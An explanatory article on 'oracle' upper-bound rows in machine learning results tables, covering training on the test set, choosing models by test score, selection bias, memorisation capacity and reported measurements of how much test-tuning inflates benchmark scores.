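# Overfitting the Test Set as an Upper-Bound Baseline in Machine Learning Papers

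## Training, validation and test data, and what an oracle row is

Machine learning researchers usually compare methods by testing the model each one produces on the same set of questions and listing the share of correct answers in a table. The comparison assumes that no model had the answers beforehand. Some tables also include a model that violates this assumption because its developers trained it on the test questions and answers, or selected it for scoring best on the test. They report its score to indicate how high scores could go. This entry is called an oracle row, after an imaginary adviser who already knows the answer.

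An oracle row openly breaks the rule that methods must not be trained or tuned on test data, which every other row depends on. Researchers also break this rule without saying so when they tune a method on the test set and report the result as an ordinary one. A whole field can gradually weaken the rule by reusing one public test set, called a benchmark, for years. Readers need some idea of the rule's purpose to interpret any of these results.

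### How researchers split their data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, so that its outputs match the known correct answers, or labels, for a collection of examples called the training data. A high score on the training data is little evidence that the model will do well on new examples. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with two imaginary students. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90% on any exam. Ellie memorises the answers to past exams, so she gets 100% when the old questions are reused but may have nothing to write when the questions are new. A model like Ellie has overfitted, meaning that it fits its training examples more closely than it fits the population they came from.

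Researchers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. They also need a second held-back set, because training does not choose the hyperparameters, such as the size of the network, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters, and when to stop. Researchers have to train several versions with different settings and keep one. Comparing the versions on the training data favours those that memorised their examples, and comparing them on the test data means the test set is no longer an independent final check. The comparison is therefore made on a separate set, the validation data. Researchers fit each version to the training data, keep the one with the best validation score, and score only that one, once, on the test set. This report calls the result validation-tuned. When examples are scarce, researchers can instead cut the training data into K parts, train K times with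 a different part held out each time, and average the K validation scores, still without using the test set.

*Dive into Deep Learning* acknowledges that in practice researchers seldom discard test data after one use, and that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies, because the book has no true test sets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why benchmarks have worked, notes that under statistical theory, test sets should be locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to download. Once somebody has used a set to choose between models, it has served as validation data, whatever its label.

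### What a test score estimates

Take a finished model that answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability p. Nobody knows p, but it is the number everyone wants, the accuracy on unseen data. Now draw n test questions from the same population. The test score is the average of n ones and zeros, each of which equals one with probability p, so over many possible test sets the score averages out at exactly p. Any single test set will miss by some amount. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

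standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since the true accuracy p is unknown, researchers use the observed score in its place. For a model that scores 72% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0142, or about 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of test sets give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so this model's true accuracy is plausibly between 69% and 75%.

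The standard error is largest when p is one half, so it is at most √(0.25/n) for any model. Halving it takes four times as many examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* uses this ceiling to show that a test set needs about 2,500 examples for one standard error to shrink to one percentage point, and 10,000 for two standard errors to do so. A stricter bound that doesn't rely on the normal approximation requires roughly 15,000. Many popular benchmarks have about 10,000 test examples, and thousands of papers a year emphasize improvements of a point or less.

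This arithmetic holds only for a fixed model that nobody chose using these test questions. The condition is easy to overlook because the formula gives a number either way. Suppose two versions of a model both have a true accuracy of 72%, but by chance one scores 71% on the test and the other 73%. Each score is a fair estimate on its own, but a developer who keeps the higher scorer will report 73%, whichever version got it. The questions are no longer a random sample with respect to that version, because the developer picked it for doing well on them. In the extreme case, a model that memorises every test question with its label scores perfectly and has to guess on anything else.

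Overfitting the training data shows up as a drop in performance on the test set. The usual three-way split has no further data to reveal overfitting to the test set, which is why Dive into Deep Learning asks, "if we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?"

### The oracle row and its three kinds

The following results table is invented. It describes an imaginary task with 1,000 test questions.

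| Row | Test accuracy | What its developers were allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, validation-tuned | 70% | They fitted an older method to the training data, chose its settings on the validation data and scored it once on the test set. |
| New method, validation-tuned | 72% | They treated their own method in exactly the same way. |
| New method, test-tuned | 74% | They fitted it to the training data only, but kept whichever version had the best test score. |
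| Model trained on the test set | 99% | They fitted its parameters to the 1,000 test questions and their answers. |

Even the ordinary comparison between the top two rows needs care. The new method leads by 20 questions. If the two models disagree on only 100 questions, with the new method right on 60 and the baseline on 40, the standard error of the lead is about one percentage point. If they disagree on 300, split 160 to 140, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the same lead could easily be luck. A reader can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone.

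The bottom two rows are oracle rows, meaning that the system used the test answers, or scores computed from them, in a way that the compared methods may not. The 99% belongs to the most drastic kind, the train-on-test row, where the developers fitted the parameters to the test examples and labels. In a real example, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained and tuned models directly on the test data of five benchmarks to confirm that the models had room to overfit. Every model family reached exactly 100% on the two image benchmarks and between 98.9% and 100% on the three language tasks. A train-on-test score is useful for that check, but like Ellie's exam result, it is a poor forecast of accuracy on new questions.

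For the 74% row, the developers trained every version of the model on the training data and used the test labels only to choose among the versions. Researchers call such a result test-tuned. In each run, Fregonara and colleagues train 30 models, each with a random combination of hyperparameters. Validation-tuning keeps the model with the highest validation accuracy, and test-tuning keeps the one with the highest test accuracy. They then score both models on the test set. The test-tuned model cannot score lower, because it has the highest test accuracy of the 30. So if the 72% and 74% rows come from the same pool of models, the test-tuned row could not have been the lower one, and some of the gap is luck.

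The amount of information each method can take from the test set helps explain the 25-point gap between 74% and 99%. Picking one of 30 versions by test score uses at most about five bits (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). The answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions can hold 1,000 bits, and a model can absorb nearly all of them when its parameters are fitted to those answers.

A third kind of oracle row, not shown in the invented table, is a per-example oracle. It takes several candidate answers for each test example and counts the example as solved if any of them is right. Two models that each get 70%, and are both right on 50% of the questions, have a per-example oracle of 90%, although neither model has improved. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) use a related oracle in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*. They study image classifiers that make 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each test image,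 keep the copies that look most trustworthy and average the predictions. Their oracle keeps the same number of copies but uses the true label to pick them. "An oracle is not a method", they write, since a deployed system has no labels. They treat it as an upper bound on any rule that chooses among the same copies, but a better classifier or better crops could exceed it.

### Human scores, the Bayes error and target-trained models

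Readers can easily mistake other reference points in papers for oracle rows. One is human performance, the share of the same questions that people answer correctly. People work without the answer key, so their score is obtained fairly, and a model could beat it. The score also depends heavily on who the people were and what they were shown. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay accepts the critics' point that test scores are especially misleading when comparing humans with machines.

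The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given population. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) covers the two-class case, where the Bayes error is the average, over all inputs, of the smaller of the two class probabilities. For example, if the correct label for a blurry image is "cat" with probability 0.8, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 20% of the time.

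The Bayes error limits accuracy only on new data, so a train-on-test row can exceed that limit. A model that memorises the test set stores whichever label each image happened to get, including the unlikely ones. If the Bayes error of the invented task were 10%, the 99% row would be nine points above the best accuracy achievable on new data. Ushio and colleagues suggest treating a test score that approaches or passes the limit as a warning that the model may have trained on the test set.

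A test error below the estimated minimum can also have causes other than overfitting the test set. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimated the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. They regrouped the classes into two, in four different ways, and estimated the uncertainty from the disagreement among about 50 people who labelled each test image. A Vision Transformer, a modern image network, had an error below the estimate in all four groupings. They suspected overfitting of the test set, so they tested on new images collected by the original procedure. The error rose but stayed below the estimate.

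Ishida and colleagues traced the mismatch to the labelling. The makers of CIFAR-10 had found images by search term, shrunk them, and asked people only to weed out mistakes. The 50 later labellers saw the shrunken images and had to pick one of ten classes, which is harder, so they disagreed more and the estimated error limit came out too high. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the 50 people's answers, its error was level with the estimate or slightly above. The limited number of labellers can't explain the high estimate, because Ushio and colleagues later proved that averaging a limited number of human labels makes the estimate too low on average, by less than 0.3 points for this dataset. A limit estimated under one labelling procedure therefore doesn't apply to labels made under another.

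The reference point most often confused with an oracle row is a model used in domain adaptation, which is also called an oracle. In domain adaptation, developers have labelled data from one source, such as one hospital's scans, and want a model for another, the target, where they have data but no labels. For comparison, they also train a model on labelled target data. *Domain Adaptation for Image Classification of Defects in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) lists this model as "Oracle (upper bound)". It has labels that the other models lack, but these are training labels, for examples separate from the test set. As long as its developers don't use the test set to choose its settings, its test score is an ordinary estimate with an ordinary standard error. It does not overfit the test set, so "target-trained model" is a better name for it.

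A model trained on the target dataset also learns that dataset's labelling habits. *VFM-UDA++* (2025), which studies pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes, therefore adds a "cross-domain oracle". This model is trained on the other labelled real-world datasets but not on Cityscapes, the dataset used for scoring. If the datasets were labelled consistently, it should perform about as well as the oracle trained on Cityscapes. A difference suggests inconsistencies between the datasets, which no adaptation method can be expected to fix.

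A target-trained model, or anything like it, is not a strict upper bound either. In 2021 the advertising company Criteo ran a competition to predict clicks and sales from aggregated counts, with random noise added for privacy, plus a small set of individual records. The reference model was trained on the full 88 million individual records, and the test set was separate. Diemert, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge*, call this model the "Skyline" and note that the competition website had "misnamed" it "Oracle". When some entries had come within 3% of it, an entrant on the competition forum, sanzgiri (2021), in *Oracle as strict upper bound?*, asked whether anyone could do better. A user called eustache (Diemert's first name) replied that the oracle was only a good model trained on the individual records, and that an exceptional model trained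 on the aggregated data might do slightly better, though the noise made this unlikely. Nobody beat the oracle, and the winner of the click task finished 2.5% behind it in log-loss, a penalty on inaccurate predicted probabilities.

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) studies adaptation between medical datasets and reports both reference points in one table. "TargetOnly" is a model trained on labelled target data. "Oracle" is a test-tuned row: the best of all the adapted models saved during training, chosen using the target labels. On a task of recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, the Oracle scored higher, with 93.2% against 90.9% for TargetOnly. But it was chosen from more than a thousand saved models and scored on the same labels used to choose it, and the whole target dataset held only 391 examples, so luck may account for some or all of the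 lead. The Oracle scored higher on four of the paper's eleven tasks, and its average across all eleven was lower, at 84.5% against 87.5%.

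## Training a model on the test set

A train-on-test score, like the 99% in the invented table, estimates the best score any model of the same family could get on those test questions, but only if training succeeds.

### What the score bounds

A model family is the set of all models that share an architecture and differ only in their parameter values. Write F for the family, S for the test set and A(f) for the share of S that model f answers correctly. The row is an attempt to find

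ceiling = the largest A(f) over all models f in F

The ceiling for an architecture is the highest test score that any model with that architecture can reach, no matter what data it was trained or tuned on. A model with a different architecture may score higher. Papers estimate the ceiling by training on the test set, but the reported score can be too low because training may not find the best model.

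The upper bound from training on the test set is a poor guide to performance on new data. In the extreme case, the model is a lookup table that stores the answers to 1,000 four-way multiple-choice test questions and guesses at random on any others. It would score 100% on the test, even if the answer key were nonsense, and about 25% on new questions.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a neural network that behaves much like this program. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained Inception, an image network with about 1.6 million parameters, to reproduce them. The network got 100% on those images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. When they trained it the same way on the true labels, it again got 100% on its training images, but it got 85.75% on the test images, 76 points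 higher than with random labels.

Averaged over many possible test sets, the ceiling is at least as high as the true accuracy of the family's best model, because that model is always one of the candidates. This constraint is very weak, since the ceiling can be 100% even on a task where no model can do better than guessing.

### Measured ceilings on five benchmarks

Fregonara and colleagues report ceilings for eight architectures on each of their five benchmarks. In each run, they drew a training set at random, with replacement, from a pool of examples and split the examples left undrawn into a validation half and a test half. They then trained 30 models on the test half, each with random hyperparameters, and took the best score on that half as the ceiling.

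| Benchmark | Test examples per run (approx.) | Ceiling | Headroom above validation-tuned models | Share of the gap closed by test-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (digits turned into short signals) | 736 | 100% | 35.4–46.0 points | 2.0–3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 100% | 4.6–7.7 points | 1.2–2.4% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 509 | 99.8–100% | 26.4–40.9 points | 4.4–6.9% |
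| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 99.1–100% | 13.6–18.7 points | 6.9–9.6% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 98.9–100% | 13.8–19.7 points | 1.0–5.5% |

On MNIST-1D, for example, the best network scored 64.59% when tuned on the validation set and 65.56% when tuned on the test set, and its ceiling was 100%. Tuning on the test set therefore closed 0.97 of the 35.41 points between the validation-tuned score and the ceiling, or about 2.7%.

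The gain can be important even though it is a small share of the headroom. With a ceiling of 100%, the headroom is just the error rate, which readers can work out without the test-trained model's row. It includes both mistakes that a better model would avoid on new data and mistakes that only a model with the answers could avoid. The 0.97-point gain is also nearly three times the network's 0.34-point lead over the runner-up.

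Even the smallest MNIST-1D network, with 1,285 parameters, memorised its roughly 736 test examples.

### Why large networks can memorise any labels

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments explain why these ceilings are so high. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any hyperparameter changes. On CIFAR-10, networks still fitted their labels perfectly after the researchers replaced the images with random noise.

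Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n different inputs, where each input is a list of d numbers. The construction goes as follows:

1. Use d parameters to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two inputs get the same one. Sort these numbers as z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ.
2. Give the network n hidden units with thresholds b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ < … < bₙ < zₙ. Unit j outputs z − bⱼ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Input 1 then activates only unit 1, input 2 activates units 1 and 2, and so on.
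3. Set the output weight of unit 1 so that input 1 gets its label. Set the weight of unit 2 so that input 2 gets its label, which leaves input 1 unchanged because input 1 doesn't activate unit 2. Continue up to input n.

An MNIST-1D signal has 40 numbers, so this construction would use 2 × 736 + 40 = 1,512 parameters to fit 736 examples, slightly more than the smallest network has. Fitting the true labels was easier for that network than fitting arbitrary ones, because true labels follow patterns. It could already classify 54% of unseen examples correctly.

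Researchers have since measured how much a network can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits, for small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) fitted to random labels. The answers to 10,000 four-option questions amount to 20,000 bits, which would fill about 5,600 parameters at the higher rate and 25,000 at the lower one. Large language models have billions of parameters, so a score of 100% after training on the test set is all but certain, and the row carries almost no information. The same spare capacity makes it a problem when test questions are accidentally included in a language model's training data.

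### Families too small to memorise

The row for a model trained on the test set becomes informative when the model family might be unable to represent the correct answers. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case. Many search systems turn each document and query into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings best match the query's. The paper examines whether d limits which sets of documents a query can return.

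Weller and colleagues removed the language model and fitted the embeddings directly to the test answers. Their test had one query for every possible pair of documents, and each query was supposed to return exactly that pair. For each embedding size, they added documents one at a time until training could no longer reach 100% accuracy. To handle 100 documents, the embeddings needed more than 18 numbers each. Extrapolating a cubic curve fitted to the results gives a limit of about 500,000 documents for embeddings of 512 numbers and 250 million for 4,096. A real system has to compute its embeddings from text, which can only restrict them further, so Weller and colleagues argue that if freely chosen embeddings fail at some size, real models of that size must fail too.

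This argument holds only if training found the best embeddings, which it almost certainly didn't. In exact arithmetic, four numbers per document are enough to rank any pair of documents first, however many documents there are. Each document gets its own angle t on a circle and the embedding (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). For any two documents, at angles a and b, some query gives the document at angle t a score equal to a constant minus (1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)). That product is zero at a and b and positive everywhere else, so those two documents always score highest. With 100 evenly spaced documents, though, the third-placed document can trail by less than 0.0001, a gap that would be lost in the rounding that large search systems apply to embeddings. The measured curve therefore describes what ordinary training can achieve, which may matter more in practice than what the embeddings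 could represent but is not a mathematical limit.

Weller and colleagues then built a test from simple sentences, with queries such as "who likes apples?" and documents listing what each person likes. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. To check whether this was because the models had not been trained on text of this kind, the researchers trained an existing model on similar sentences about other likes. The share of correct documents in its top ten rose from near zero to 2.8% at most, so unfamiliar text was not the main problem. When they trained the model on the test set instead, it learned the task.

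Even then, versions with embeddings of 64 numbers made mistakes, although freely chosen embeddings of 12 numbers had been enough for the 46 documents relevant to the queries. The embeddings were long enough, so the mistakes must come from the network that turns text into embeddings or from how it was trained.

### Frozen representations

Researchers often freeze a trained network and fit only a small classifier, called a probe, to its representation, the numbers it computes for each input. Fitting the probe to the test examples can show whether the representation still contains the information that the task needs, but only if the probe is too small to memorise the labels. A linear probe that gives yes-or-no answers from 512 numbers can fit any labels for 513 examples, barring special coincidences among the inputs. It can fit about half of all possible labellings of 1,026 examples, and almost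 none when there are far more. A perfect fit to 400 test examples is therefore no evidence that the representation separates the classes, while a perfect fit to 10,000 would be strong evidence.

For more flexible probes, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a control task, in which researchers fit the same probe to arbitrary labels. If the probe does equally well, its score on the real labels reflects its capacity. The same check would suit any train-on-test result.

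A model trained on the test set can memorize the answers even when most of it is frozen, so freezing doesn't by itself make the row informative. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, froze language models and trained only small add-on modules, which stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. A module with 37,000 parameters held about 110,000 bits, while the answers to 1,000 four-way questions take up 2,000. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few extra input vectors, stored just 0.19 bits per parameter, but its total capacity was still more than three times the size of the answer key.

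*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) used the test set to look for the weak part of systems that flag images from classes a classifier has never seen. One part of such a system computes a representation of the image, and another scores how unusual that representation looks. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a random novel image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the best ordinary system reached 0.724. Replacing its scoring part with a detector trained on labelled examples of the novel classes raised AUROC to 0.828. Training the representation as well, on all the data including the test images, raised it to 0.857. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 were 0.787, 0.983 and 0.997.

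Only the last figure in each series comes from training on the test set. The detector learned from separate validation images, which makes it closer to a target-trained model. Garrepalli concluded that researchers should work mainly on the scoring part, since replacing it gave the larger gain on both benchmarks. He also treated 0.857 as the best the architecture could do. That is hard to believe, because image networks easily memorise random labels. A network that had fully memorised the classes of the test images should have separated novel from familiar ones almost perfectly. The 0.857 probably reflects how he trained the network, and better representations may give a larger gain than the 0.029 he measured.

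### Checking that a model can learn at all

Developers also train a model on a few examples and score it on the same ones to find bugs. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a model that reads raw bytes, describes a test that uses 16 identical copies of a short string that repeats the sentence "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". If a network cannot bring its loss, the penalty that training minimises, close to zero on this string, the code or the training settings have a defect. Passing this test is "necessary and not sufficient" for a useful model. Results also vary between runs, and two runs with the same random seed reached lowest losses of 0.227 and 0.31.

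Checking that a model can overfit the test set finds faults such as parameters that never update or a learning rate that is far too high. It misses at least one common bug, in which the code pairs each question with another question's answer, because a large network will memorise the wrong pairs, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. The check also doesn't need test data, since a handful of training examples works just as well.

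### Why the score can be below 100%

Conflicting labels are one reason a model trained on the test set can score below 100%. If identical inputs have different labels, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get some examples wrong. It does best by giving each distinct input its most common label. If ten of the invented questions each appeared twice, with a different answer each time, no such model could score above 99%, which happens to be the score in the invented row.

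When the labels are measurements, it is also normal for a model's error on fitted data to be below the noise level. *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026) models the weight of seeds as they take up water, and repeated weighings differ by a typical amount σ. A model that predicts the average of three weighings exactly has a typical error of σ√(2/3), or about 0.82σ, on those three. Its error on a new weighing would be at least σ.

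Inputs can also lack the information that decides the answer. For a model large enough to memorise, this lowers the score only if examples with different labels have identical inputs. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) describes a programming case in which a language model writes several candidate programs and the tests for choosing among them. If a correct and an incorrect program pass and fail the same tests, no selector that uses only the test results can tell them apart. The paper therefore calculates a separate, lower ceiling for such selectors.

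Researchers need a different ceiling to find out how much missing information limits accuracy on new data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) defines one as the best prediction that anyone could make for the whole population from the available information, and warns that estimating it too low makes a method seem closer to the ceiling than it is. A train-on-test row that is too low has the same effect. If training had stalled at 90% in the MNIST-1D example, test-tuning would have appeared to close 3.8% of the gap instead of 2.7%.

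Training can fail to fit the data even when the model family has ample capacity. AlexNet, an older image network, fitted 99.82% of the random CIFAR-10 labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but failed to fit them with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameter values. The training method also matters. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training answers. Ordinary training on the answers stored 92% of the secret information. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret that could be rewarded. A train-on-test row made with reinforcement learning could fall far short of the ceiling for the same reason.

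The ceilings for the language tasks are harder to explain. The lowest, 98.9% on CoLA, means that a model got about 20 of 1,763 sentences wrong after training on all of them. The models had between 12 and 142 million parameters and the answers take up at most 1,763 bits, so lack of capacity can't be the reason. Fregonara and colleagues don't give a cause. In their main experiments they trained the language models for at most ten passes through the data, and if they kept that limit here, training may have stopped too early. Another possibility is that some identical sentences have opposite labels. Counting such sentences and training one model for much longer would show which it was.

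## Choosing one model by its test score

Choosing a model by its test score makes that score too high on average, because a version can score highest through luck as well as quality. However, the score can't reach 100% this way, as it can when a model is trained on the test set.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

The two versions in the earlier example each have a true accuracy of 72%. Each has roughly an even chance of scoring above 72% on the test, so the chance that neither does is about one in four. With 30 such versions whose errors are independent, that chance falls to about one in a billion, so the highest score is almost certain to be above their true accuracy.

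Selection bias is the average size of this excess. Economists call the effect the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and noise in decisions, describes classroom auctions in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. The bidder who most overestimates the jar's value tends to win.

A short argument limits how large the excess can be. Write each score as the true accuracy plus an error, and treat the errors as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which is the standard error. Let M be the largest of the K errors, and let E[·] mean the average over many possible test sets. Then for any positive number λ,

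e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ K · e^(λ²σ²/2)

The first inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. For the second, each of the K errors contributes a positive term of the form e^(λ × error), and e^(λM) is one of those terms, so it can't exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K)/σ, and there the inequality becomes

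selection bias ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

This holds even if the errors are not independent. It also holds if the models are not equally good, because the chosen model's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool.

The bound is loose when K is small. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference, gives the exact average maximum of 30 independent draws as 2.04 standard deviations, while the bound gives 2.61. In the invented task, with 1,000 questions and a standard error of 1.42 points, the best of 30 versions that all have a true accuracy of 72% would score 72 + 2.04 × 1.42 ≈ 74.9% on average. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the average maximum as (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which works for K from 2 to 100 million. The last row of the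 following table uses this formula.

| Versions tried (K) | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Average best score when all have 72% true accuracy | Limit from σ√(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.6% | 77.3% |

In the invented table, the test-tuned score was 74%, two points above the validation-tuned score. Picking the best of thirty equally good versions with independent errors would have produced a larger lead by luck alone. The lead from luck grows slowly with the number of versions, rising by only 1.7 points from 30 versions to 1,000. It shrinks faster as the test gets longer, halving with four times as many questions.

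### Why shared test questions cancel much of the luck

Real models don't make independent errors. If a test set happens to contain many easy questions, every model scores higher and their ranking stays the same, so only luck that differs between models can affect which one ranks first.

How much luck differs between two models depends on how often they disagree, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. If two equally accurate models disagree on a share d of the n questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of d/n. Each model contributes half of this, so the standard error in the formulas above becomes √(d/(2n)). Two independent models at 72% disagree on 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 40% of questions, which gives the original standard error of 1.42 points. If models at this accuracy disagree on only 10%, the standard error is 0.71 points, and the best of 30 scores 73.4% on average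 instead of 74.9%.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) measured this agreement for 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. All 66 models classified 27.8% of the images correctly, and none classified the hardest 4.7% correctly. Reducing disagreement from 38% to 15% cuts the chance variation in the difference between two models' scores by a little over a third.

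Versions from a single search also resemble each other. Mania and colleagues trained 320 networks with random hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, saved each one ten times during training, and found that the saved models agreed far more often than they would by chance. They also compared 20 network designs from an automated search. These averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors were independent. Although they agreed more often than the ImageNet models, the reduction in luck is again a little over a third.

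Mania and colleagues used the similarity between models' predictions to estimate how many models can be evaluated on the same test set. Under a standard guarantee that ignores this similarity, 257,397 models can be evaluated on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with at most a 5% risk that any score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than one percentage point. Taking similarity into account raises the number about fourfold. Both figures assume that nobody designs later models in response to earlier scores.

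Differences in quality between versions also reduce selection bias. If one version is five points better than all the others, it will usually score highest, and its score is then almost a fair estimate. Luck affects the choice most when several versions are nearly tied for first place.

### An experiment with 36,000 models

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much inflation is left after these effects. For each of the eight architectures on each of the five benchmarks, they repeated the 30-model run 30 times with a fresh split of the data each time, for a total of 36,000 models. On the image benchmarks they varied settings such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed that fixes a network's starting parameters. On the language tasks they also varied the number of passes through the data and the length of the warm-up, the initial period of training when the learning rate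 rises from zero.

The inflation is the test-tuned model's test score minus the validation-tuned model's test score from the same run. Since the validation and test halves were random and of equal size, selecting on either half should give equally good models on average, in which case the average inflation equals the selection bias.

The following table gives the inflation in percentage points. For comparison, the fourth column shows the calculated inflation that 30 equally good models with independent errors would produce, which is 2.04 standard errors at each benchmark's average accuracy and test-set size.

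| Benchmark | Inflation, lowest to highest architecture | Average inflation | Inflation with equal, independent models | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.76–2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.21–0.29 |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.75–2.73 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.21–1.41 |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.76–0.97 |

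The average inflation was positive for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, and was between a quarter and a half of the calculated figure. Test-tuning gained nothing in 41% of runs on MNIST-1D, 48% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on MRPC, almost always because both rules had picked the same model. The random seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the measured influence of the hyperparameters, so the gains did not come just from finding a lucky seed.

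Fregonara and colleagues compare the inflation with the run-to-run standard deviation, which measures how much a validation-tuned score varies when they repeat the whole procedure with new data splits and new random settings. The inflation was smaller in 35 of the 40 cases. The exceptions were four architectures on MRPC, and the small language model DistilBERT on RTE, where the inflation was 1.25 times the standard deviation. They conclude that the harm is comparable to ordinary experimental noise.

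This comparison makes the inflation look more harmless than it is. Researchers can reduce noise by averaging repeated runs, and the average of 30 runs has a standard deviation about 5.5 times smaller than that of a single run. Averaging doesn't reduce the inflation, because the inflation always raises the score.

To see whether the gain on CIFAR-10 was real, Fregonara and colleagues rescored the chosen models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected by the original procedure. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the gain disappeared. (All the models score about eight points lower on the new images, for reasons that have little to do with tuning.) When they picked the models that did best on CIFAR-10.1, the average rose to 86.55%. That gain of 0.39 points is a new selection bias, about 3.2 times the 0.12 points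 on the original images. This is close to the ratio the formula predicts, since the standard error is about 3.4 times larger on the smaller set. The check covers only the benchmark with the least inflation, and there is no equivalent check for the language tasks.

### What test-tuning does to rankings

A reader who only wants to know which model is better may not care that every score is a point too high. Fregonara and colleagues therefore ranked the eight architectures on each benchmark by average score and checked how test-tuning changed the order. When they used the test-tuned score for one architecture and validation-tuned scores for its rivals, that architecture moved up in 18 of 40 cases (eight architectures on five benchmarks). When they test-tuned all eight, an architecture overtook a rival in only 2 of the 40 cases, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. The pairs that swapped places were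 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, much less than the run-to-run standard deviation, and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to compare test-tuned results with each other but unfair to compare them with validation-tuned ones. Researchers who have to compare a new method with published test-tuned scores could therefore test-tune their own method too, as long as they say so. Fregonara and colleagues add that they do not want to make the practice normal.

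The rankings in this experiment are averages over 30 runs with 30 different test sets, whereas a public benchmark has one test set and a paper may report one run. Within a single run, the test-tuned and validation-tuned rankings of the eight architectures disagreed on between 1.0 (CIFAR-10) and 3.6 (MRPC) of the 28 pairs. Two validation-tuned runs disagreed on more, 2.5 to 7.2 pairs, so the problem isn't specific to test-tuning. A single results table can't reliably rank close models, whether they were tuned on the test set or the validation set.

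The gain from test-tuning also varied slightly between architectures. On RTE it was 1.26 points for the strongest and 2.81 for the weakest, which narrowed the gap between them by about a point and a half. The weakest was 14 points behind, so its rank didn't change, but a model one point behind would have taken the lead with the same gain.

### Larger searches, smarter searches and closer rivals

Fregonara and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used random search, which does not use earlier scores to choose the next settings, and made only 30 tries per run. They also say that the CIFAR-10 architectures differed too much in quality for tuning to change their ranking.

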